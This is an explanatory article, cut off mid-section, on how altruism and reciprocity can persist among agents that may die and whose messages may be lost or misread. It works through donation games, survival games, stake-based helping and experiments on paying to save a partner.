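# How altruism can arise among agents that may be destroyed and cannot rely on their messages

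## Altruism, agent loss and unreliable messages: the basic terms and games

In evolutionary biology and game theory, altruism is behaviour that benefits another and leaves the one who performs it worse off. In a standard example, a vervet monkey that sees a predator may give an alarm call, which warns its group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, the call also draws attention to the caller and makes an attack on it more likely. Predators come back, so this situation recurs. Suppose callers sometimes die, and wind or distance sometimes keeps a call from reaching anyone. The caller then runs the same risk whether or not the call gets through, and it cannot tell whether it helped.

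A monkey that keeps quiet avoids the risk of calling and still benefits from everyone else's calls. Other things being equal, it should leave more offspring than the callers, and calling should disappear. Biologists and game theorists have offered several explanations for why it persists. Survivors may need one another, favours may be returned, a good reputation may bring benefits, some tasks may require several agents at once, and the beneficiaries may be relatives. All of these depend, in different ways, on who stays alive and on what the survivors know about each other.

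### What counts as altruistic

An altruistic act leaves the agent who does it worse off and benefits another. The definition depends only on these consequences, which biologists measure in reproductive fitness, meaning the expected number of offspring. Game theorists use payoffs, which can stand for offspring, survival, money or anything else an agent can gain or lose. *The Limits of Our Explanation* sets out the biologist W. D. Hamilton's scheme, which sorts social behaviour by its effect on both parties. Mutual benefit leaves both better off, selfishness helps the actor and harms the other, altruism harms the actor and helps the other, and spite harms both. Joining a herd is usually mutual benefit and needs no special theory to explain it, since both the newcomer and the herd become safer.

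Whether an act leaves an agent worse off can depend on the period considered. Vampire bats die if they go without food for more than a couple of days, and a bat that has fed will often regurgitate blood for a group member that has not. The donor is worse off that night, but may come out ahead over its lifetime if the other bat later returns the favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prefers to count effects over the whole lifetime, so that a gift repaid with profit is not altruism. It accepts the awkward result that most models of "reciprocal altruism" are then misnamed. For agents that may die at any time, it is more useful to judge an act by its immediate effect on the donor, because the donor has certainly given up the blood and may never be repaid. On this broader usage the bat's gift is altruistic, and the remaining question is what, if anything, makes up for the donor's sacrifice.

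Psychological altruism, by contrast, depends on motive. It means wanting another's good for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes this as an ultimate desire, one that an agent does not hold as a means to something else. A desire to walk to Main Street because the best espresso is there is instrumental. But if someone wants a friend's pain to stop, and not because of anything further that this would bring, they have an ultimate desire for the friend's well-being.

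Altruistic behaviour and altruistic motives can occur separately. A sterile worker ant gives up all reproduction for the colony, presumably without wanting anything. A parent may love a child entirely for the child's sake, but biologists don't count the parent's care as altruistic because raising offspring typically increases the parent's own fitness. Explaining how helping is advantageous therefore does not by itself settle the old debate about whether people ever help unselfishly.

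### Norms and habits of helping

A norm is a group's shared rule for how to act and how to judge the acts of others. In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) build each norm from an action rule and an assessment rule. The action rule determines whether an agent helps, given its own reputation and that of the agent in need. The assessment rule then determines that agent's new reputation, based on what it did. A group of rescuers might have the action rule "go back for anyone in good standing" and the assessment rule "think badly of whoever could have gone back and did not".

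A habit of helping lacks the second part and does not depend on what other people do or think. Cristina Bicchieri's *Diagnosing Norms* gives the example of umbrellas, which people put up when it rains, whatever their neighbours are doing. By contrast, people follow a social norm because they expect others to follow it (an empirical expectation) and believe others think it ought to be followed (a normative expectation). If either expectation disappears, many of them will stop following the norm.

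A norm can affect behavior even when nobody seems to obey it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's report that starving hunters among the Ik people went out alone to avoid sharing what they caught. An observer would have seen no sharing, but the hunters would have had no reason to hide without a norm of sharing.

Bicchieri's account requires agents with beliefs about other agents' beliefs, whereas Glynatsi and colleagues' norms can be look-up tables that a very simple program could follow. On both accounts, though, a norm, unlike a habit, depends on information about other agents. A monkey with a fixed habit of calling will keep calling if the others fall silent. But a group that relies on a norm may stop helping because its members have lost track of who still helps, even though each would have been willing to continue.

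### Two games

The donation game is the simplest model of an altruistic act. One agent, the donor, can incur a cost c to give another agent a benefit b, where b is greater than c. If b = 3 and c = 1, a donor who helps loses 1 and the recipient gains 3. If the donor refuses, neither agent gains or loses anything. The cost can also represent a risk. If the donor's life is worth 10 and a rescue carries a one-in-ten chance of killing the donor, the expected cost is 1.

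Often both players can help. In an example from *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks*, two people each produce a blood factor that the other lacks, and each must decide whether to donate it. With b = 3 and c = 1 this is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which defecting (refusing to help) gives each player a higher payoff whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 instead in the 1980s, when he invited people to submit computer programs that would play the game against each other over many rounds. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, reran his second contest from the surviving code with the same payoffs.

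| What the players do | Donation game, b = 3 and c = 1 | Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 each | 3 each |
| One cooperates, the other defects | −1 for the cooperator, 3 for the defector | 0 for the cooperator, 5 for the defector |
| Both defect | 0 each | 1 each |

In a single round of the donation game, if the partner helps, a player gets 2 by helping and 3 by refusing. If the partner refuses, the player gets −1 by helping and 0 by refusing. Refusing is better by 1 in both cases because it saves the cost c. In Axelrod's version, defecting is better by 2 against a cooperator and by 1 against a defector. So in both games each player defects, and they get 0 each in the donation game instead of 2, and 1 each in Axelrod's version instead of 3.

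Better communication would not change this. Two players who have promised to help each other still face the same payoffs when they choose, and each still gains by breaking the promise. Something outside the single round has to make up for what the helper gives up. This could be another meeting with the same partner, an onlooker who will remember, or some reason why the partner's survival matters to the helper.

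### How a behaviour spreads, and when it lasts

A behaviour can become common in at least three ways. Under selection, agents that earn more leave more offspring or copies, which inherit the behaviour. These agents can be programs. In an enlarged tournament that Knight and colleagues ran, several of the best performers came from evolutionary algorithms, which keep and vary the programs that score well. Under imitation, agents copy others' behaviour, often that of agents who seem to be doing well. Under learning, a single agent repeats what has brought it rewards. This kind of learning is very old and doesn't require much of a brain, since even sea slugs can do it.

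Death counts differently in each. Selection registers it in full, because a caller that dies young leaves few offspring. Imitation registers only what the survivors noticed, so a rescuer who died in front of a crowd may find imitators or frighten them off, while one who died alone does neither. An animal that learns from its own rewards learns nothing from its own death. (A program in simulated training can, because the same learner carries on into the next run.)

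In the donation game, all three processes favour refusal if nothing else is added. Suppose agents meet at random, both partners choose, and nine in ten agents always help. A helper then earns 1.7 on average and a refuser 2.7. Refusers earn 1 more whatever the share of helpers, so their share grows until no helpers are left. Everyone then earns 0, compared with 2 if everyone helped.

Biologists call a behaviour evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, a rare alternative cannot displace it. John Maynard Smith and George Price published the idea in 1973. Maynard Smith credited Price with it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evolutionary Game Theory*. Several definitions are now in use. Glynatsi and colleagues use a strict one, which requires that when almost everyone follows a norm, a tiny minority following another earns strictly less.

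By this test, unconditional helping fails, since a lone refuser among helpers earns 3 while they earn 2. Unconditional refusal passes, since a lone helper among refusers earns −1 while they earn 0. A stable behaviour need not be good for anybody, and its stability doesn't explain how it became common. Glynatsi and colleagues also test each norm against one rival at a time, so a mixture of rivals might still succeed against a norm that resists each of them alone. The test also assumes that the rival is rare. A lone helper in a large, well-mixed population almost never meets another helper, but helpers who live close together or are related meet far more often, which changes their average payoffs.

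### How agents and messages fail

Agent loss is the death, destruction, shutdown or permanent removal of a member of the group. Its effect depends on who is lost. A helper that dies in the attempt suffers the greatest possible loss and cannot receive anything in return. If the agent it once helped dies, that agent can never return the favour. If a witness dies, the only memory of a good deed may be lost.

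Message loss occurs when an agent sends a message that never arrives. A lost warning provides none of its benefit b, but the caller still loses c by sending it. With b = 3 and c = 1, a call that gets through four times in five has an expected benefit of 2.4, while the caller loses 1 each time. If fewer than one call in three gets through, the group as a whole loses more from the calls than it gains.

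An implementation error, in which an agent means to do one thing and does another, has a different effect. In Glynatsi and colleagues' model, a would-be helper sometimes fails to help, for instance because it lacks the resources, and then bears no cost. An error rate of one in five lowers the benefit to 2.4 and the cost to 0.8, so the benefit is still three times the cost. The harm comes afterwards, when others treat the failure as a refusal. When Knight and colleagues flipped one move in a hundred at random in Axelrod's contest, the average rate of cooperation fell from 0.75 to 0.65. That is a large drop for so little noise, although they note that the comparison is a bit unfair to programs whose writers had not been told to expect mistakes.

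In a perception error, the act or message arrives but the receiver misreads it. Some agents are more prone to this error than others. In *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity*, Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2024) assume that bystanders sometimes mistake help for refusal or refusal for help, while the two agents involved always know what happened. That assumption is reasonable for a shared meal but less so for a warning, where even the animal that was saved may not know who called.

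Missing an act can do less harm than misreading it. In Le and Baek's (2025) model, from *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness*, each onlooker sees a given act only with a certain probability. In the long run this probability drops out of the equations, because an onlooker who misses an act keeps its existing opinion. Opinions therefore take longer to form but end up the same. Errors of judgement remain in the equations. The result assumes that opinions have time to settle, which may not happen in a group that keeps losing members.

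Finally, the receiver may be unable to check who sent a message. An animal could give a false alarm to scare others away from a fruit tree and eat the fruit itself, and an agent that helps under a borrowed name gives someone else the credit. Cuckoos exploit a similar failure, since birds feed whatever chick is in the nest. However, Okasha (2013), in *Notes to Biological Altruism*, observes that returned favours may evolve without partners recognising each other if each individual deals with only one or a few others in its lifetime, presumably because there is then little doubt about who the partner is.

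An agent often cannot tell these failures apart. A monkey that hears no warning before an attack does not know whether its neighbour saw nothing, called and went unheard, was already dead, or kept quiet to save itself. Only the last is a refusal. Monkeys that always punish silence will therefore also punish neighbours that did not refuse, but selfish neighbours will escape punishment if silence is always excused.

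### Help that must be seen and help that need not be

How much this matters depends on where the helper's return comes from. Barclay (2025), in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*, distinguishes help that benefits the helper only if somebody observes it from help that benefits the helper regardless. Returning favours, building a reputation and showing off one's qualities are of the first kind, because they leave the helper worse off unless the recipient or a third party notices the help and later treats the helper better for it.

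Other kinds of help can benefit the helper even if nobody learns of them. An animal that saves a close relative may gain in evolutionary terms whether or not the relative finds out, because the two are likely to share the genes involved. The same is true when an agent has a stake in another, meaning that it benefits from the other's continued existence. Barclay gives the example of a tree that grows leaves for its own benefit but also shades the animals underneath. Those animals benefit from protecting the tree, even though it will never know they did. A partner in a long exchange of favours can be valuable in the same way, and Barclay uses a model to calculate how much it is worth giving up to keep such a partner alive.

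A single act of help can benefit an agent both by improving its reputation and by protecting its stake in the recipient's survival, and being seen may make the agent more willing to give help it already had reason to give. The two motives still offer different explanations for help given in secret. Many researchers have treated such help as a side effect of caring about reputation, since an agent can rarely be sure that nobody will find out and so helps as a precaution. Barclay argues that a stake in the other's survival can produce the same behaviour even when the helper gives no thought to being discovered. More secrecy should reduce help motivated by reputation. It should not affect help motivated by a stake in the other agent, which should depend instead on whether that agent can be readily replaced.

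Unreliable messages therefore do the most damage to help that benefits the helper only if others know about it, because a lost report, a misread act or a wrong name can each deprive the helper of its return. Help that benefits the helper even when nobody knows who gave it avoids this problem, unless the help is itself a message, such as an alarm call. A monkey with a stake in its neighbours' survival gains from warning them even if they never learn who called, but only if they hear the call.

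## Helping others survive because being left alone is worse

Two animals that face the same danger can each benefit from helping the other survive, because each would be worse off alone. The naturalist Peter Kropotkin argued in 1902 that this was a major force in evolution. He had seen animals in northern Eurasia work together to survive winters and migrations that a lone animal had little chance of surviving, and he called this mutual aid. Wakeley and Nowak (2019), in *A two-player iterated survival game*, point out a gap in his argument. Even if two animals are safer together, one may do better still by leaving the risks to the other. Whether it does depends largely on how bad it is to be left alone.

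### The survival game

Eshel and Weinshall (1988), in *Cooperation in a repeated game with random payment function*, studied players who meet repeatedly in a game whose rules change at random. The result of one encounter affects a player's ability to take part in the next. They proved that, under plausible assumptions, players who each make their best reply to the other will cooperate in some encounters that would be prisoner's dilemmas in isolation.

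Wakeley and Nowak's version is simpler because the payoffs stay fixed. Two players face the same danger n times, such as n very cold nights or n predator attacks. Each player's chance of surviving a step depends on what it and its partner do. If one dies, the other must face the remaining steps alone. The only payoff is being alive at the end. Each player either cooperates throughout or defects throughout, whatever the other does.

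*The consequences of switching strategies in a two-player iterated survival game* (Salagnac and Wakeley, 2021) follows one player, who is always in one of three states. Let x be the player's chance of surviving a step with a partner, y the partner's chance of surviving that step, and s the loner survival probability, the chance that a player whose partner has died survives one more step.

- **Alive with a partner.** After the next step, both are alive with probability xy, the player is alive alone with probability x(1 − y), and the player is dead with probability 1 − x.
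- **Alive alone.** The player survives each further step with probability s.
- **Dead.** The player stays dead.

A player can reach the end alive in two ways. Either both players survive all n steps, or the partner dies at some step and the player finishes alone. Adding up the second possibility over every step at which the partner might die gives

chance of surviving n steps = (xy)ⁿ + x(1 − y) × [sⁿ − (xy)ⁿ] / (s − xy).

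Defecting raises x, the player's own safety in the current step. It also lowers y, which makes the player more likely to face s from then on.

### A ten-step example

Salagnac and Wakeley turn Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 into probabilities of surviving one step. A player who defects against a cooperator survives with probability 0.99, and the cooperator with probability 0.94. Two cooperators each survive with probability 0.97, and two defectors with probability 0.95. Each step alone is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting raises a player's survival probability by 0.02 against a cooperator and by 0.01 against a defector.

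Putting these values into the formula with n = 10 gives the following chances of being alive at the end.

| Loner survival probability | The player | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | cooperates | 0.580 | 0.498 |
| 0.5 | defects | 0.554 | 0.401 |
| 0.95 | cooperates | 0.719 | 0.541 |
| 0.95 | defects | 0.829 | 0.599 |

When an agent left alone has a 0.5 chance of surviving each step, cooperating is better whatever the partner does. Two cooperators have a 0.544 chance of both being alive after ten steps. If one defects, this falls to 0.487. Defecting raises an agent's chance of outliving its partner and finishing alone, but only from 0.036 to 0.067, because few loners last long. That gain of about 0.03 doesn't make up for the loss of nearly 0.06.

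When a loner survives each step with probability 0.95, defecting is better whatever the partner does. A loner then survives all ten steps with probability 0.599, the same as a defector paired with another defector, so a defecting partner provides no benefit. A cooperating partner still helps, since 0.97 is better than 0.95, but not enough to justify giving up the extra 0.02 from defecting in every step.

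Whether cooperating is better than defecting also depends on the number of steps. With a loner survival probability of 0.5, cooperating with a cooperator becomes the better choice at six steps, while cooperating with a defector is already better at three. In the ten-step game, cooperating with a cooperator is better as long as the loner survival probability is below about 0.70, and cooperating with a defector is better up to about 0.88. The range is wider with a defector because, with these numbers, cooperating lowers the player's own chance of survival by only 0.01 and raises its partner's by 0.04, whereas with a cooperator it lowers the player's own by 0.02 and raises its partner's by 0.03.

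Wakeley and Nowak prove that cooperators do better than defectors in a long enough game, even if each step is a prisoner's dilemma, under two conditions. Two cooperators must be more likely to both survive a step than any other pair is, and this probability must also be higher than any loner's chance of surviving the step. For the values above, the chance that both cooperators survive a step is 0.97 × 0.97, or about 0.94, so a loner survival probability of 0.9 would be low enough if the game had enough steps. However, the absolute advantage becomes very small as the game gets longer, because everyone's chance of surviving approaches zero.

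None of this requires communication. The players don't remember or respond to what their partners did, so a lost message or a misread act changes nothing. An implementation error does harm only in the step in which it occurs, because the partner doesn't retaliate. If a player who means to cooperate fails to one time in ten, its cooperating partner's chance of surviving a step falls from 0.97 to 0.967.

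### Why some defection remains at the end

Players who must do the same thing throughout a game cannot exploit its ending. Salagnac and Wakeley let each player switch once from cooperating to defecting, at a step the player chooses before the game begins. Defecting is always better in the last step, because the partner's survival is no longer useful and defecting raises the player's own chance of surviving that step.

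In an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma of known length, backward induction rules out cooperation. Both players will defect in the last round whatever happens, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In the survival game, this reasoning extends only a few steps back from the end, because a player who defects earlier risks spending more steps alone.

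Against a partner who always cooperates, and with a loner survival probability of 0.5, a player in the ten-step game survives with probability 0.580 if it never defects. Defecting in the last step raises this to 0.591, and defecting in the last two raises it to 0.594. A third defection lowers it slightly, and defecting throughout lowers it to 0.554. Two defections are also best in any longer game, because the best number depends only on how many steps remain.

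The partner can reason in the same way. For these step values, Salagnac and Wakeley find that both players can settle on defecting exactly once if the loner survival probability is below about 0.32. At 0.5, no number of defections suits them both. If the partner defects once, it is better to defect twice, but if the partner defects twice, it is better to defect only once, because by then the danger of ending up alone is too great. This assumes that the players know when the game will end. Agents that don't know which attack will be the last can't time their defections as precisely.

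Two players can also get stuck defecting far more than is good for either of them. Salagnac and Wakeley give a twenty-step example with slightly different step values (0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.93) and a loner survival probability of 0.86. If both players defect in the same number of final steps, anywhere from four to fifteen, neither can do better by changing alone. Their formula gives each player a survival probability of about 0.36 with four defections and 0.26 with fifteen, compared with 0.38 if both cooperated throughout.

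Communication would help two players who are both about to defect fifteen times, because both would gain by agreeing to defect only four times. They would keep this agreement without enforcement, but they would not keep an agreement to cooperate throughout, because each would gain by defecting near the end. If the message proposing four defections never arrives, both players still defect fifteen times, which loses much of the cooperation but not all of it.

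### Larger groups and harsher conditions

In *Survivor's dilemma*, Kayser and Lampert (2021) extend the idea to any number of players and measure success by life expectancy, assuming that players who live longer leave more offspring. They find that free-riding harms the defector even if nobody notices or punishes it, because the cheated partner dies early and leaves the defector exposed.

With two players, cooperation in the model spreads only if enough of the population cooperates to begin with. With three players, cooperators can spread under some conditions even when everyone else defects.

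Kayser and Lampert also find that two-player cooperation needs fewer initial cooperators when the environment is less volatile. This suggests that hardship does not always encourage mutual aid, probably because danger makes a partner more useful while both are alive but also shortens the time they can expect to have together. Wakeley and Nowak describe an earlier model, by Garay, in which the first effect is stronger. In that model, two animals defend themselves against a predator, and in some cases helpers can spread among selfish animals if there is more than one attack but not if there is only one.

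Smirnov (2025), in *High Cost of Survival Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation*, reaches a similar result in a different way. His players receive ordinary prisoner's dilemma payoffs, such as food or money, and must pay a fixed cost after each round to stay alive. A player whose payoff doesn't cover the cost drops out for good. Each player either always cooperates or always defects.

Suppose the payoffs are Axelrod's and survival takes 0.5 per round. Two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each, so both pairs survive. But a cooperator whose partner defects earns 0 and drops out. The defector earns 5 from that partner and then nothing more, whereas two cooperators have each earned 6 after the second round and 30 after the tenth. A defector among cooperators therefore does worse than they do in any game of two rounds or more.

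In less extreme conditions, an exploited cooperator might survive for a while. Smirnov shows that a population of cooperators is then stable if

(expected length of a cooperative partnership) / (expected length of an exploitative one) > (payoff for exploiting) / (payoff for mutual cooperation).

With Axelrod's payoffs, the right-hand side is 5/3, so if two cooperators can expect ten rounds together, an exploitative partnership must last fewer than six rounds on average.

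The same reasoning applies to groups, although a defector in a group can live off several cooperators who keep one another alive. Suppose each surviving cooperator gives a member a benefit of 3, and cooperating uses up 1. In Smirnov's model, a member who defects keeps that 1 but ends up worse off if the defection reduces the number of surviving cooperators by more than one-third of a cooperator on average. A group close to failing would easily meet this condition. A large, comfortable group probably wouldn't, because one member's refusal hardly affects anyone's survival.

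Smirnov also ran a simulation with 1,000 agents, 30% of them cooperators at the start. Pairs played up to four rounds per generation, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1. When survival used up 1 unit of payoff per round, exploited cooperators received just enough to stay alive, and defectors took over. When it used up 2, defectors did better at first but then ran out of cooperators to exploit, and cooperation became predominant.

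This result depends partly on the starting share of 30%. In the simple version of Smirnov's model, a lone cooperator among defectors always does worse than they do, because it earns the lowest payoff in its first round and may die as a result. A high cost of survival can therefore protect cooperation that is already fairly common, but it can't produce it from nothing. If the cost is so high that even two cooperators can't meet it, nobody lives long enough for cooperation to be worthwhile.

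Hardship therefore favours helping only when agents can survive together but would struggle alone. The models also leave out a lot. In Smirnov's, survival always requires the same amount of resources, and agents cannot change their behaviour when they are close to starving.

### What a partner's survival is worth

Being safer in company is one source of a stake in others, and Barclay lists several more. Parents have a stake in each other because they raise young together, and in-laws because they share relatives. Members of larger groups may be better at finding food, noticing predators or fighting off rivals, which biologists call group augmentation. Researchers have used many names for the general idea, including interdependence and pseudoreciprocity. Pseudoreciprocity refers to help that benefits the helper because the recipient goes on doing something useful for its own reasons, rather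 than to return the help.

Barclay's model applies to partners who exchange favours, each gaining b − c per round. If the partnership continues after each round with probability w, it lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, including the current one, and is worth (b − c)/(1 − w) to each partner. With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, each gains 2 per round for an expected ten rounds, or 20 in total. If one partner will certainly be lost unless somebody saves it, and cannot be replaced, it is worth the other giving up as much as 20 to save it.

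Most help is less decisive. Suppose that help raises the partner's chance of surviving the current round by some amount, and that an agent whose partner is lost has a chance f of finding a replacement who is just as good. Barclay shows that help which nobody sees pays when

(1 − f) × (rise in the partner's chance of survival) × (b − c)/(1 − w) > a,

where a is the cost of helping. The reasoning is short. Help makes a difference only if the partner would otherwise have been lost, and even then it gains nothing if a replacement was available.

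Take the partnership worth 20, and suppose the helper gives up 1 to raise the partner's chance of survival from 0.90 to 0.98. If a lost partner cannot be replaced (f = 0), helping brings an expected return of 0.08 × 20 = 1.6, which is more than the helper gives up. If there is an even chance of a replacement (f = 0.5), the expected return is only 0.8, which is less than the helper gives up. With the same partner and the same danger, helping is worthwhile only when f is below 0.375.

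Suppose that the partner and a potential replacement both see what happens, and that they treat a failure to help as a defection and never cooperate with that agent again. With f = 0.5, the same help is then worth a sacrifice of up to 19.8, because refusing would forfeit nearly all future cooperation. Having other partners available usually makes agents more willing to help in public, since they may need those partners later. In this example, it does so only if observers hold a failure to help against an agent more than 80% of the time. Otherwise, it makes agents less willing to help, even in public, because they have less to lose if the present partner is destroyed.

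When an agent helps because it has a stake in its partner's survival, unreliable communication matters mainly before the act, because the helper needs to know that its partner is in danger. If a distress call never arrives, there will be no rescue, however large the stake. False calls also make responding less worthwhile. If only half of all calls are genuine and the helper loses 1 each time it responds, the return in the example falls from 1.6 to 0.8, and ignoring the calls becomes the better policy. When the stake comes from exchanging favours, misunderstandings can also reduce it, since a partnership that keeps breaking down is worth less than 20.

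### Experiments on saving a partner in secret

Pleasant and Barclay, in *Mutual Cooperation Gives You a Stake in Your Partner’s Welfare*, tested whether people behave this way. They paired participants anonymously for a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators earned 4 cents each per round and two defectors earned nothing. If only one defected, the defector earned 8 cents and the cooperator lost 2.

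After five rounds, some participants received an offer. In one version, they learned that their partner had a 10% chance of surviving to the next round, and that they could pay a few cents to raise this to 90%. If the partner didn't survive, the game would end. In a control version, the payment added 7 cents to the partner's final earnings and had no effect on whether the game continued. The partner never found out about the offer in either version.

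The second experiment also had an "asocial" version, in which participants were paired but each did a separate gambling task, so the other person's survival did not benefit them. The supplement to Pleasant and Barclay's paper reports how many people paid to help, counting only pairs whose behaviour was the same in all five rounds.

| Pair and type of help | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
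| Always cooperated, help keeps the partner in the game | 82% | 95% |
| Always cooperated, help adds to the partner's earnings | 53% | 68% |
| Always defected, help keeps the partner in the game | 39% | 53% |
| Always defected, help adds to the partner's earnings | 33% | 40% |
| Separate tasks, help keeps the other person in the session | – | 69% |

People who had been cooperating were much more willing to keep their partner in the game than to give their partner money. For pairs who had been defecting, the difference was small and could have been due to chance. One would expect this if people had a stake in cooperative partners and little or none in others.

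Kindness alone doesn't seem to explain the helping, even though saving somebody who earns 4 cents per round is a more generous gift than 7 cents. The gambling task in the asocial version also paid 4 cents per round on average, so survival was worth about as much to the recipient as in a cooperative pair, but 69% helped, compared with 95% in the cooperative pairs. Gratitude towards a cooperative partner might explain some of that gap, but grateful people should also have been generous when the payment went to the partner's earnings, and only 68% were.

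People in cooperative pairs may also have been nicer to begin with, since Pleasant and Barclay could not randomly assign participants a cooperative partner. To reduce this problem, they looked only at people who had cooperated in the first round, before learning anything about their partner. In the first experiment, 83% of those who ended up in cooperative pairs paid to save their partner, compared with 53% of those in uncooperative pairs. When the payment only added to earnings, 49% and 41% paid.

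The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The prediction was that a history of cooperation would matter more when the partner's survival was at risk than when only money was. This effect was not significant in either experiment alone by the usual two-tailed test (p = 0.07 and p = 0.10), but it was when the two were combined (p = 0.007). When Pleasant and Barclay added the answers of participants who made the choice only hypothetically, uncooperative pairs also helped more when survival was at risk, though the effect was smaller than in cooperative pairs. A stake in the partner's survival isn't the only reason people help, since 69% paid to help someone who could do nothing for them. However, they paid only a few cents, and "dying" meant leaving an online game.

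In a third experiment, a participant whose partner didn't survive would continue with a third player. The offer showed whether this player had cooperated in an earlier game. Barclay reports that people were less willing to save their partner when the replacement was a cooperator than when it was a defector or there was no replacement.

### Partners who can be replaced

An agent has no stake in a partner's survival if somebody else can provide the same benefits. In Barclay's formula this is the case f = 1, where the return from unseen help is zero however long the partnership might have lasted and however little the help requires of the helper. If the alternative is better than the present partner, the agent may even gain from the partner's death.

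*Is there something more to friendship than reciprocity?*, from the University of California, Santa Barbara, compares people in desperate trouble to bad credit risks. They may never be able to return a favour, so partners who are only exchanging favours do better to abandon them and look elsewhere. People can avoid this by becoming irreplaceable to a few others, who then have a reason to help even when repayment is unlikely. Such friends are rare and valuable, so each has a stake in the other, which can deepen the attachment on both sides.

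Barclay suggests that anything that makes partners hard to replace should have a similar effect, such as slow courtship, initiation rituals, shared secrets and living together. Each would make losing a partner worse for an agent, and so make the agent more likely to help. By the same reasoning, a group that can replace lost members quickly and easily should have less unseen help among its members, although the group as a whole may be safer.

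An agent also has a stake only in what makes its partner useful. In Barclay's model, an agent benefits when its partner is alive and able to cooperate, but not from the partner's wealth or number of offspring. This matches the experiments, in which members of cooperative pairs paid more readily for their partner's survival than for their partner's earnings.

### Agents that can manage alone

An agent that does well enough alone has little reason to protect its partner. In the ten-step example, raising the loner survival probability from 0.5 to 0.95 was enough to make defection the better choice against any partner. Salagnac and Wakeley derive a cutoff for this probability, above which the best response to a fully cooperative partner is to defect from the first step, however long the game. With the example's values, the cutoff is about 0.951, which is below the 0.97 survival probability of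 a cooperator paired with another cooperator. So an agent may be better off with a cooperative partner than alone and still do best by exploiting that partner until the partner dies.

To find out how common such cases are, Salagnac and Wakeley drew a million random sets of survival probabilities in which each step was a prisoner's dilemma. When the probabilities could take any value between 0 and 1, extra defection was always advantageous in 67% of the games they kept. This share fell to 23% in milder games, where the survival probability was at least 0.9 for players in pairs and at least 0.7 for loners. These percentages depend on how they drew the numbers and don't measure how often real animals face each kind of game. But they show that cooperation in survival games isn't confined to a few carefully chosen values.

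These symmetric models do not address unequal partners. If one agent would die without its partner but the partner could survive alone, only the weaker agent has a strong reason to help. The stronger one might still help if the weaker one were useful in some other way, for instance as a lookout.

### Sacrifice that is certain to kill the helper

The survival game can also show how much danger an agent should accept to save its partner. Suppose that two cooperators have ten steps left, with the same step values as before, and that one of them is about to die. The other can certainly save it, but has a probability r of being killed in the attempt. If it does nothing, it must face the ten steps alone. Rescue is the better choice when

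(1 − r) × (chance of surviving ten steps with the partner) > (chance of surviving ten steps alone).

With a loner survival probability of 0.5, the helper's chance of surviving is 0.580 with a partner and about 0.001 alone. It should attempt the rescue even if it is 99.8% likely to die in the attempt, because its chances are worse if it is left alone. With a loner survival probability of 0.95, the chances are 0.719 with a partner and 0.599 alone, so the helper should accept a risk of at most about 17%.

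Concern for one's own survival can therefore justify very dangerous rescues. But if r = 1, the left-hand side is zero and no stake, however large, makes the rescue worthwhile. The helper benefits from a stake only through what the partner does afterwards, and must survive to receive that benefit.

Some helpers might still go to certain death because they misjudge the danger. If an agent can't tell a risky rescue from a certainly fatal one, a fixed habit of attempting both could benefit it on average, provided that the fatal ones are rare enough. Once it can tell them apart, its interest in not being left alone gives it no reason to attempt the fatal ones. If it knowingly attempts one anyway, the explanation must involve a benefit that doesn't depend on its own survival, such as the survival of its relatives.

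## Returning favours when acts are misread and partners may die

Biologists call it direct reciprocity when two agents meet repeatedly and each helps now because the other is likely to help later. Robert Trivers set out the idea in 1971. According to *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, his conditions included a high probability that the two will meet again. The risk of death lowers that probability, and a misread act can end the exchange even when both partners are alive and willing to continue.

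### How likely the next meeting must be

The best-known way of returning favours is tit for tat. A player using it helps in the first round and then copies whatever its partner did in the previous one. Suppose that two such players are in the donation game and meet again after each round with probability w. If one of them refuses once and then goes back to helping, it saves c now. Its partner will refuse in the next round, if there is one, so the player can expect to lose wb. Helping is the better choice when

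wb > c, or w > c/b.

Permanent refusal leads to the same condition. The refuser gets b once and nothing afterwards, while a helper expects (b − c)/(1 − w), which is larger whenever w > c/b. With b = 3, w must exceed 1/3 if c = 1 and 2/3 if c = 2.

Partners can meet again only if both are alive. If each survives a round with probability s, and their deaths are independent, then w, the chance that they meet again, is at most s². With b = 3 and c = 1, reciprocity then requires each partner to have a better than 58% chance of surviving each round. If c is 2, this rises to 82%. Survivors may also lose touch. If s = 0.9 and two survivors find each other nine times in ten, w is only 0.73. If partners tend to die in the same attack, w can be higher than s², but never higher than s.

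Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Critical dynamics in the evolution of stochastic strategies*, simulated this kind of loss. They placed 1,024 players on a grid, where each played its eight neighbours once per update. Each player's strategy consisted of five inherited probabilities, one for the first move with a new partner and one for each possible outcome of the pair's last round. After every update, the program removed some players at random and replaced them with offspring of other players, favouring those with high scores. At a removal rate of 1%, a pair lasts about 50 rounds on average.

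With few removals and few mutations, the players evolved to cooperate 99% of the time after mutual cooperation but only 23% of the time after a partner had exploited them. Raising the removal rate alone led the population to defect. Kinship may explain part of this effect, since neighbours on the grid were often related and faster turnover made players less likely to face a relative's strategy. Cooperation still evolved when offspring could land anywhere on the grid, but over a much narrower range of removal and mutation rates.

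### How one mistake becomes a feud

Suppose two players of tit for tat have been helping each other, and one of them, A, refuses by mistake. In the next round, B copies the refusal while A helps. Then A copies B's refusal while B helps. They keep taking turns refusing until another mistake occurs, and each earns an average of (b − c)/2 per round, half of what they earned before.

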